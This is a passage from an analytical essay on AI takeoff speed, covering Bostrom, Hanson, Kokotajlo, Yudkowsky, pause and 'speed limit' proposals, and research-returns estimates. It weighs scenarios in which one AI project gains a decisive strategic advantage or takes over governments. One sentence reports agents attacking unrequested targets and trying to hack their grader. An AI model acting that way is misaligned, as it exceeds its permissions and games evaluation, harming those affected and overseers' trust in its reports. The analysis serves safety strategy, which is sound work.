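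Hanson argued that intelligence is an average over many skills, which depend on a great many separate mental parts, so "there's no one place to improve it", in a passage Brundage quotes. A project that wanted to outdo everyone would have to improve thousands of parts faster than the rest of the world did. Better software would help it write better software, but it would help outsiders too. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for its growth. Hanson compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop, then waving it about in the town square.

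Hanson allowed one exception, for emulations of the human brain. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the first one that works might bring a sudden gain.

He also complained that Bostrom mentions some factors that would make a local takeoff more or less likely but never argues that people should expect one. That is too harsh. Bostrom argues in chapter 4 that a slow takeoff is improbable, and in chapter 5 he infers from the historical gaps that a fast one would probably have a single winner. But the inference is missing a premise. Bostrom's baselines stay fixed at 2014 levels, so a project can complete its takeoff without being far ahead of its contemporaries. The argument in chapter 5 depends on the stronger claim that most of the improvement stays inside one project.

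Large language models count partly against Hanson. One general training method improved their translation, programming and mathematics together, so there was nearly a single place to make improvements. But competing companies soon built similar models, as he would have expected.

In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a project could win without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Suppose a field produces 1,000 new ideas a year. The leading project produces 100 of them and keeps them secret, while everyone else publishes. At the end of the year, the project can use all 1,000 ideas, but its rivals can use only 900.

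Kokotajlo applied this to the gradual takeoff that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected, which would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last three centuries. In naval warfare, for example, one ship of a new type could sometimes have beaten an entire fleet of the old type. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, so he put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even in a gradual takeoff.

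A few months later, he realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A stock of 100 secret ideas gives a project a year's lead if the field produces 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks' lead if it produces 1,000. A project's lead in time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, unless its stock of secrets grows just as quickly. He concluded that for a project contributing only a small share of the progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

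Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument, but he still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to win. It might be able to take over a government from within, through lobbying and activism, rather than having to fight a war against one. If he is right, the number of winners in a longer takeoff depends heavily on how concentrated the research is, which the takeoff's duration alone doesn't determine.

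This limits how much of Bostrom's case depends on speed. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs the book's argument for AI safety work as seven premises, none of which specifies how long a takeoff lasts. The second premise is that some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. A fast takeoff can support that premise, but so can a moderate takeoff with concentrated research.

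### Getting the first system right

If there is only one winner, it matters enormously whether that system is safe. Yudkowsky (2008) made this point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the essay from which Bostrom took the comparison between Einstein and the village idiot. He sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one capable and well-funded group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone.

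A local strategy can work in principle if the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, determines everything that happens afterwards. People would then have to build a safe AI only once, but doing so would be extremely difficult because they would have to succeed on their first try and before any less careful rival. Yudkowsky said his strategy focused on this scenario.

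If AIs improved gradually and no single one could do worldwide damage, a majoritarian strategy would be enough. Researchers could copy each other's successes, and the law could penalize those whose AIs caused harm. The first system would have no special importance, although a good example would help everyone who came later.

If no first system were decisive, and any single bad AI could still destroy everything, people would need a unanimous strategy. Yudkowsky considered that case hopeless, and compared it to dealing from a deck of cards, where the ace of clubs has to turn up eventually. So a slow takeoff gives people more time, but it may also require them to get every system right instead of just one.

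Bostrom writes on page 95 that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence "would probably have a decisive strategic advantage". This is consistent with chapter 5 only because he has already judged fast and moderate takeoffs more likely than slow ones, though read alone it seems to cover takeoffs of any length. In a slow takeoff, the first superintelligence might have several near-equals, and making it safe wouldn't determine how the others behaved.

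### Watching projects and relying on institutions

Bostrom expects governments to nationalize any project on their territory that they think is close to a takeoff. A powerful state might steal or destroy a project abroad. Whether states could act in time depends on how fast the takeoff is. In a moderate takeoff, a state could use its existing powers to shut down a project after the takeoff had begun. In a fast takeoff, it would have to intervene beforehand, so someone would need to recognize the danger from the system's abilities while it was still below human level.

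Bostrom wasn't confident that governments would notice a promising AI project and act on it. In 2014, intelligence agencies didn't appear to be looking very hard for such projects. Officials might avoid the subject if it became associated with hype or religious controversy, and companies might lobby to protect their profits. Even good intelligence reports may not move politicians. To get the Manhattan Project started, the physicist Leó Szilárd had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even when the project was running at full scale.

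Bostrom also thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it required only a personal computer. That is out of date for the most capable systems, which companies now train in very large data centres. Governments can find those buildings much more easily than they could find a programmer at home, and can do so well before a takeoff, which makes monitoring more practical at every takeoff speed.

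International agreements need even more notice. At Reykjavík in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, since the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows. Bostrom infers that countries may need to build a close and trusting relationship before they can collaborate on a technology this important. Even a year is unlikely to be long enough for that. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly concludes that agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions are feasible only if people begin them before the explosion. The prospect of a short takeoff is therefore a reason to work on institutions sooner rather than count on them to improvise later.

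Institutions have much better prospects in a slow takeoff because they have more time. But the years of change could themselves be disruptive. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that capable but less than superhuman AI would transform the economy and society before the most serious danger arrived. The post still considers a slow takeoff more likely to end well, but not unambiguously safer.

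Moderate takeoffs pose their own problem, because Bostrom thinks that a rapid upheaval lasting months or years could give small groups unusual influence. He imagines digital workers flooding the labour market over several years, and mass protests by the people they replace. The upheaval might make radical solutions possible, or it might prevent any organized response.

People may also be able to influence the speed of takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think strategists should usually try to make a slow takeoff more likely, and that assuming a fast one is a mistake. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain and would probably be hard to understand. A strategist who assumes a fast takeoff should oppose it, because an opaque system is harder to control. But the opacity might also make the system worse at improving itself, which would slow the takeoff, so a strategist who thinks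 people can still change the speed might prefer neuromorphic AI.

### Planning for the worst case

The strongest reason to think that Bostrom's caution made little practical difference is that people can prepare for a fast takeoff without expecting one. Yudkowsky had been making this argument for years, and *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* traces it to his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which has a section on assumptions that are "conservative" for Friendly AI, his term for AI that is reliably benevolent. A forecaster may think it conservative to predict that a new technology will have modest effects, but a safety engineer's conservative design is one that will work even if the effects are enormous.

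In 2008, Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, but he wasn't willing to be very precise about it. He wrote that a good strategy shouldn't leave people worse off if no jump comes. He was more worried about strategies designed for slow-growing AIs that would fail catastrophically if a jump came. He proposed preparing for the first AI to be decisive and switching to a majoritarian strategy if it wasn't. He expected the technical work to be useful either way.

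Even Yudkowsky's 2008 advice didn't require certainty about a fast takeoff. Someone who found Bostrom's 2014 estimate more reasonable could still follow that advice.

Bostrom makes a related argument on page 86, though it isn't strictly about speed. He says private individuals can make the most difference if states and other big players remain largely unaware of a coming intelligence explosion, or if early activists affect how those players get involved. Activists who want the greatest expected impact may therefore wish to plan mostly for these "high-leverage scenarios", even if they think it more likely that the big players will control everything. A fast takeoff could catch states unprepared, but a slow one that governments ignored for its first ten years would also give activists high leverage.

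Both arguments fail if preparing for one case does enough damage in another. Goetz pointed this out in 2008 during his exchange with Yudkowsky about the keyhole. Suppose situation A has a 90% chance of happening and kills everyone unless somebody prevents it. Situation B has the other 10%, and people would survive it without intervention. A strategy gives people a 1% chance of surviving A but makes B deadly. Although it targets the situation that is nine times as likely, it lowers their overall chance of survival from 10% to 0.9%, because it adds 0.9 percentage points through A and removes 10 through B.

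By the same arithmetic, Goetz's probabilities make the strategy worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of surviving B by less than 9 percentage points. If A and B are equally likely, the limit falls to 1 point. Confidence in a fast takeoff therefore matters a great deal for strategies that make a slow one more dangerous, and much less for those that are harmless in a slow one, which is the condition Yudkowsky set for his own strategy.

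Harmless preparation can still be the wrong choice if the money would do more good elsewhere. Take an invented example, in which a donor can fund either control research or the training of regulators and, for simplicity, takeoffs are either fast or slow. Control research raises the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points in a fast takeoff, but by only 0.02 points in a slow one, because a hundred times as much research will follow. Training regulators adds nothing in a fast takeoff and 0.5 points in a slow one. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, control research is the better choice when

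2p + 0.02(1 − p) > 0.5(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 19%. A donor whose confidence fell from 95% to 50% should still fund control research, but one whose confidence fell to 10% should switch to regulators. If training regulators were worth 4 points in a slow takeoff, the break-even probability would be about 67%, and the fall from 95% to 50% would be enough to change the decision.

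Research on control comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's condition, since people can publish it and use it in a takeoff of any length. A secret project to build the first safe superintelligence is more like Goetz's example. It might save everyone if there can be only one winner, but if there would otherwise have been several cautious projects with decades to work, it could frighten the others into racing and create the danger its founders wanted to prevent.

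## What takeoff speed implies for when to build and when to prepare

Someone who has decided to fund control research or train regulators still has to decide when to do it. "Timing" can mean when a takeoff will start, when people must finish preparing, or whether to hasten or delay superintelligence. A forecaster can infer almost nothing about the start date from takeoff speed. Only a slow takeoff can move the deadline for preparing by decades. Takeoff speed matters less to the choice between hastening and delaying than a reader of *Superintelligence* might expect.

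### The start date

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years if he had a Manhattan Project behind him. He never got one, so his forecast was never tested. Bostrom, in another early forecast, put the chance of superintelligence within forty years at more than half.

By 2014 Bostrom had stopped relying on a date. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he wrote that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict with any precision when one would come. He thought one was somewhat likely within the century.

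This made his argument much harder to refute by waiting. Like Good's four steps, it concerned only what would happen after the machine arrived, so a missed forecast date would not count against it.

If an argument survives a failed forecast only because nobody can test it yet, its survival is not evidence for it. An argument about takeoff speed also doesn't tell planners when takeoff would start. A government that knows a takeoff will last a year still doesn't know whether to hire anyone this decade, so it needs a separate forecast, such as one based on the expert surveys Bostrom used.

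### The deadline for preparing

People have to finish their preparations while they can still use them. Suppose human-level AI arrives in year S, the takeoff lasts D years, and people can still intervene for a fraction u of that time. If preparing takes P years, they must begin by

S + uD − P.

In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, the crossover comes at month nine. If that is the last point at which people can intervene, u is 0.75. With the same fraction and ten years of preparation, the deadlines are:

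| Takeoff | Time left to intervene | Latest date to begin preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | A day and a half | 10 years before human-level AI |
| One year | Nine months | 9¼ years before human-level AI |
| Thirty years | 22½ years | 12½ years after human-level AI |

Lengthening the takeoff from two days to a year moves the deadline by only nine months. That hardly mattered in 2014, when the start date was uncertain by decades. Bostrom's restatement mostly replaced a confident forecast of a fast takeoff with a judgement that it would be fast or moderate, so it gave people almost no reason to begin preparing later. Only a slow takeoff would have given them a reason, and he thought that improbable.

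The nine months matter much more when human-level AI is close. If it is eighteen months away, a team that needs two more years would finish six months late in a two-day takeoff, but with three months to spare in a one-year takeoff.

Uncertainty about how long the takeoff will last is a reason to start preparing early. If a planner gives a two-day takeoff a 20% chance, a one-year takeoff 40% and a thirty-year takeoff 40%, people would have an average of about twelve years to intervene after human-level AI arrives. But a planner who counted on having that long would have a 60% chance of being too late.

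A better approach is to weigh the harm of being late against the waste of being early. If each year of lateness does h units of harm and each year of earliness wastes c units, the planner does best to accept a chance of being late equal to c/(c + h). If a year of lateness is nine times as bad as a year of earliness, that chance is 10%. With the odds above, the planner should be ready by the time human-level AI arrives, because the two-day takeoff alone has a 20% chance. Planning for the thirty-year takeoff instead would require more than 90% confidence in it, far more than Bostrom's more modest claim supports.

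The best objection to preparing early is that people may not know enough to do it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were far more informative.

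In 2014, Bostrom expected experience to be much less useful. He thought solving the control problem would take foresight and theoretical insight, with little room for trial and error, and that people would have no direct experience of an intelligence explosion until it was too late. If he was right, researchers could do much of the work decades in advance.

Events have supported Amodei's view here. In one incident he cites, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading them. Nobody could have studied that behaviour in 2014. But this is only a reason to expect some preparation to be late. Theory, hiring and treaties don't require a capable model, and a short takeoff leaves little time for the work that does.

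### Whether to hasten or delay

Bostrom takes up this question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, and his answer depends on whose interests count. From what he calls the impersonal perspective, everyone counts equally whenever they live, including people who will be born only if civilization survives, so avoiding a permanent catastrophe matters more than almost anything else. From the person-affecting perspective, only people who already exist or who will exist whatever is decided count.

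Bostrom begins with the impersonal case for building superintelligence soon. It could protect people from asteroids, natural pandemics, and many accidents and wars. It could also make other new technologies safer, so it might be better to have it before, say, advanced nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, and the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

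As Bostrom points out, this assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it comes. If the extra years cut its risk from 20% to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 19%, slightly better than rushing. He expected the risk to fall a good deal over several decades, because people had only recently recognized the control problem and most of the best ideas about it were less than about ten years old. Societies might also become wiser and more cooperative. He considered the need for control research a very strong reason not to want superintelligence extremely early.

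None of these arguments requires a particular takeoff speed, but starting later is worth less if the takeoff will be long, because most of the control research would then be done during the takeoff.

Bostrom uses takeoff speed when he distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates with time, like the danger to a soldier who keeps his head above a parapet. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and going faster needn't reduce it, just as running through a minefield at twice the speed doesn't halve the danger. He thought that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff were fast. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and not much on whether the takeoff lasted twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

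He then argued that a ten-year delay would add little risk if it came while the world was fairly safe, because some other existential catastrophe was very unlikely in those ten years. The extra preparation could considerably reduce the later step risk.

This is a good argument for postponing the start of a takeoff, but a weaker one for stretching out a takeoff that has begun. During a thirty-year takeoff, people would live for decades with machines powerful enough to cause wars or help terrorists but not yet able to prevent war or terrorism. That is a state risk, so a longer takeoff would add to it. Someone who wants "more time" therefore needs to specify whether they want it before or after human-level AI.

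Takeoff speed also matters to Bostrom's argument about computer hardware. Faster chips would bring human-level AI sooner and, if the right software arrived last, leave a larger overhang, which would shorten the takeoff. People would have less time to respond, and the AI would need fewer processors, which would make it harder to contain. Small projects could also compete more easily with large projects, and Bostrom thought the large ones might be more careful. The main advantage he saw was that a shorter takeoff would be more likely to produce a singleton, which could prevent later conflicts.

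On balance, Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was undesirable from the impersonal perspective, though he doubted anyone could do much to slow it. If Grace was right that projects would use up most of the overhang before reaching human level, the main effect of faster chips would be to make takeoff start sooner.

The person-affecting argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Almost everyone alive today will die within a century unless something changes, and a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing. People who care mainly about those already alive therefore have a reason to accept more risk to get superintelligence sooner. Bostrom's 2014 discussion of this argument is about a page long.

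### Bostrom's timing model of 2026

Twelve years later, Bostrom returned to the question in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If people have forty years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

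Launching now or never aren't the only options, so he adds safety research. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if people launch today, and r the rate at which research reduces that chance. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r)·ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

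or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 50%, it gives:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits make sense when research progresses at an intermediate pace. If progress is very slow, people gain too little from the delay to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, they soon have most of the benefit of waiting.

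This formula doesn't include takeoff duration. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, and says in a footnote that the real process may be more gradual but that the same considerations should apply. They probably do apply to the basic trade-off between deaths and risk, but they apply less well to the length of the wait, because in a gradual takeoff the machines keep changing while people wait.

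A later version of the model, which bears more directly on speed, has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone has a system capable of general human-level work or better, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it fully. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the beginning of Phase 2, when researchers can test the real system and get its help. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is also worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach it.

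This is a large change from 2014, when Bostrom saw little room for trial and error in control research. It moves some of the most valuable work to the point when a takeoff might begin. But Phase 2 is possible only if people can pause at that point. If a system could go from human level to superintelligence in two days, they could pause only if they had arranged beforehand to hold it back. Bostrom's recent advice is therefore easiest to follow in a moderate or slow takeoff, or a fast one that its developers can postpone.

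He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If people stop training new AI systems but keep improving chips and algorithms, a large overhang may build up and make progress explosive when the pause ends. Countries might cheat, or move the work into secret military programmes. A pause too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to try again. He considers it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone and use up some of its lead, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

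In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. That description fits the parts that favour hurrying through Phase 1, but it leaves out the pause. Bostrom was also answering a narrower question than most people want answered. In a note above the forum version, he said he had set aside the impersonal analysis, and in the comments he added that the person-affecting stance wasn't the one he would endorse all things considered. His new emphasis on speed comes mostly from whose interests he counts, and *Superintelligence* had already described the person-affecting perspective as favouring speed.

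### What a 60- to 90-day wait would buy

Amodei's 2026 proposals are about the pace of a takeoff he thinks may be close. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if people used the time well.

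In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that it could grow over time. Amodei still rejected a general pause, which he thought was infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

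OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a different proposal on the same day. According to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), they wanted a limit on capability relative to humans that would move over time. Developers whose models crossed a threshold would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. This would give researchers as long as they needed, whereas a fixed wait ends on schedule even if nobody has solved the problem. But someone would have to measure a model's ability before it crossed the threshold, which would be very difficult if the model reached it within hours.

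Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's wait in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each successive AI model. It isn't much longer because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind.

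Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reached similar figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with a lot of uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement. Both delays are well short of Amodei's year or two.

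A short delay can still be worthwhile. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 1% of people would die during a five-month delay. By his person-affecting standard, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about one percentage point.

How much the wait achieves depends heavily on the length of the takeoff.

If takeoff lasts two days, waiting beforehand could be enormously valuable or worthless. Suppose developers finish a human-level model and keep it away from AI research for 90 days. They would have 45 times as long as the takeoff itself to study the model before it took off. But they would have to enforce the rule almost perfectly, because the whole takeoff could happen during a lapse of one weekend. And if a rival less than 90 days behind ignored the rule, it would finish first.

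After the 90 days, the takeoff would still last two days unless each improved version also had to wait 90 days. Ten such waits would add nearly two and a half years, which is more than Amodei asked for. But someone would have to decide what counts as a new version of a program that may be rewriting itself continuously.

In a one-year takeoff with the crossover at month nine, the wait would slow progress little at first. Before the crossover, removing all of the machine's help would still leave more than half the pace, and the wait would remove only the difference between the newest model and the one before it. Once the machine did 90% of the work, removing all its help would cut the pace to a tenth.

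The best time for a 90-day wait is therefore around month nine. If developers couldn't make much progress without the newest model, the wait would stretch the last three months of the takeoff to nearly six, and researchers could spend the extra time on a system close to the dangerous one. The leader in Bostrom's example is six months ahead of its rival, so it could wait once and stay ahead. A second wait would use up its lead unless the rival also had to wait.

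In a thirty-year takeoff, a ninety-day wait would take up less than 1% of the time. If an improved model appeared every year, researchers would have months to study each one before the next arrived, even if no rule required a wait. Requiring one would therefore do little harm or good, though an agency that already had the power to impose a wait could lengthen it if a model turned out to be dangerous.

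Some of Amodei's critics think waiting a few months is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed, optimistically in his view, that a self-improving series of AI systems would take six more generations to become dangerous. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He wants developers to stop altogether. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter.

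Their disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how long it will take to solve the control problem. If it takes a year or two, a longer wait than his might provide enough time in a moderate takeoff. If it takes twenty years, people would need to stop a fast or moderate takeoff before it began, and the difference between two days and one year would hardly affect what they should do.

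## Surveys, research returns and AI-assisted AI research as evidence on speed

When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, he had almost no measurements of effort or recalcitrance. Since then, researchers have surveyed AI experts, estimated how much work it takes to improve software, and measured how much AI speeds up the companies that build it. The newest measurements point to a takeoff of months to years, though they cover the lead-up to a takeoff rather than the takeoff itself.

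### What AI researchers expect

Bostrom took the survey evidence in his book from a poll that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Bostrom and Müller's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a repost of a paper first published in 2016, includes their letter to the most-cited researchers, which warned that the results "will only reflect the actual views of researchers if we get nearly everybody". In total, 170 people (31%) replied, including 29 of the hundred most-cited researchers.

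The poll asked respondents to assume that machines could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then estimated the probability that within two years, and within thirty, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The most-cited researchers gave 5% and 50%.

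Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017) criticized the poll for including too many experts from "weird futurist conferences". The gap between the answers of the most-cited researchers and everyone else suggests that a more ordinary sample would have expected a slower takeoff.

Katja Grace, who had criticized Bostrom's chapter in 2014, later led a series of larger surveys. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), she and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two major AI conferences, and 352 replied. They defined human-level AI more strictly than Bostrom and Müller, as unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of reaching human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty.

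The most recent large survey in the series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), has answers from 2,778 researchers, although only about 300 of them saw each question about an intelligence explosion. One question asked how likely it was that a particular argument was broadly correct. According to the argument, if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer was 41–60%. A separate question asked for the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after reaching human level, and the median answer was 10%.

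These two answers are compatible, because the argument is only that feedback *could* speed progress up, and someone can accept that while thinking it probably won't happen. Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. In the 2016 survey, half of them rated the argument at 40% or less, and 29% rated it above 60%.

The answers to both questions had hardly changed since 2016, which is a little suspicious. Between 2016 and 2023, AI went from programs that could barely write a paragraph to ones that could pass professional exams, so a forecast based on evidence about AI progress should probably have changed. Bostrom and Müller's respondents also gave a 10% chance for the two-year period, although their survey defined human-level AI much more loosely. Many people may answer 10% when they think something is unlikely but possible.

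None of these surveys can distinguish Yudkowsky's claim from Bostrom's, because the shortest period they covered was two years. A respondent who expects a takeoff of a week and one who expects a takeoff of twenty months would give the same answers.

The newest study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is a set of interviews about how AI that automates AI research would change the rate of progress. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, "even faster and better than the last time", with growth "beyond our comprehension". This definition doesn't specify a duration either. It also combines acceleration with incomprehensibility, so a researcher who expects progress to become five times as fast but stay comprehensible has no clear way to answer. Interviews like these are better for learning people's reasons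 than for estimating how long a takeoff would last.

### Estimating the returns to research

Once AI did all the research on its own software, growth would speed up if the returns parameter, r, were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Economists have to estimate r from a period when people did nearly all of that research.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and their stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort triples every year. They assume that efficiency also triples, so that training a model to a given standard takes a third as much computing as the year before. That gives r = ln 3/ln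 3 = 1.

Efficiency is much harder to measure than staff numbers, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected vary widely. Some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and others cover the whole process of developing a model. If effort triples every year, they imply these values of r:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What it covers | Implied r |
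|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | Whole process | 2.1 |

The tenfold estimate, from 2026, is the newest. Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold one, so their r of about 1 is near the middle of the range but isn't settled.

Dividing growth rates works only if both have been fairly steady, and it can give the wrong answer even then. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared several methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and found that this one probably overstates returns substantially for computer chess. Chess was also where they had the best data, from the open-source program Stockfish, and their preferred estimate there was 0.825. For four other kinds of software they could give only wide 90% intervals:

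| Kind of software | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The other intervals are consistent with either an accelerating takeoff or one that slows down from the start.

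These results have lost some of their uncertainty in being passed on. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sums them up as returns "on the order of 1.25" and mentions computer chess as one of the examples, although the chess estimate was well below 1. (Its modellers did allow for a tenfold range of uncertainty in the parameter they derived from it.)

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A companion study by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. Both studies rely heavily on the 2024 estimates, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, so three publications with an r a little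 above 1 are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to this shortage of good data and argues that only new experiments can resolve it.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more efficiency, which takes 15% more research effort if r is 1. In that case, each point must make AI research at least 15% more productive to produce the extra research needed for the next point.

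They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this test, AI progress in September 2026 still depended on companies hiring more people and buying more chips. However, they noted that the gain per point had been rising. The result is also sensitive to r. At 9% per point, the feedback would sustain itself if r were above about 1.7, which corresponds to efficiency growing about 6.5-fold a year. That is between the two highest estimates in the first table.

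### Whether computing power limits the gain

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. Suppose AI made researchers a thousand times as productive but they had no more chips. Progress might still speed up enormously if they could use the extra thought to choose better experiments. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, progress would speed up only until good ideas kept all the chips busy.

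Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce eventually limits progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending and staffing of four AI companies. Researchers and chips were substitutes in their basic model, but complements when they accounted for useful experiments getting larger as the best models get larger. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

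That is a fair description, and the data may never support a better one. Companies have always increased staff and chips together, so their history contains few cases in which one grew a thousandfold while the other stayed constant.

Eth and Davidson accept that computing power and the time it takes to train a model from scratch are real constraints, but they think researchers could work around both, for example by testing ideas on smaller models or improving an existing model without retraining it. These workarounds make a rapid software takeoff possible but don't show how rapid it would be. Small experiments can replace large ones only when their results hold for large models, and Whitfill and Wu's second model suggests that researchers often need the large experiments.

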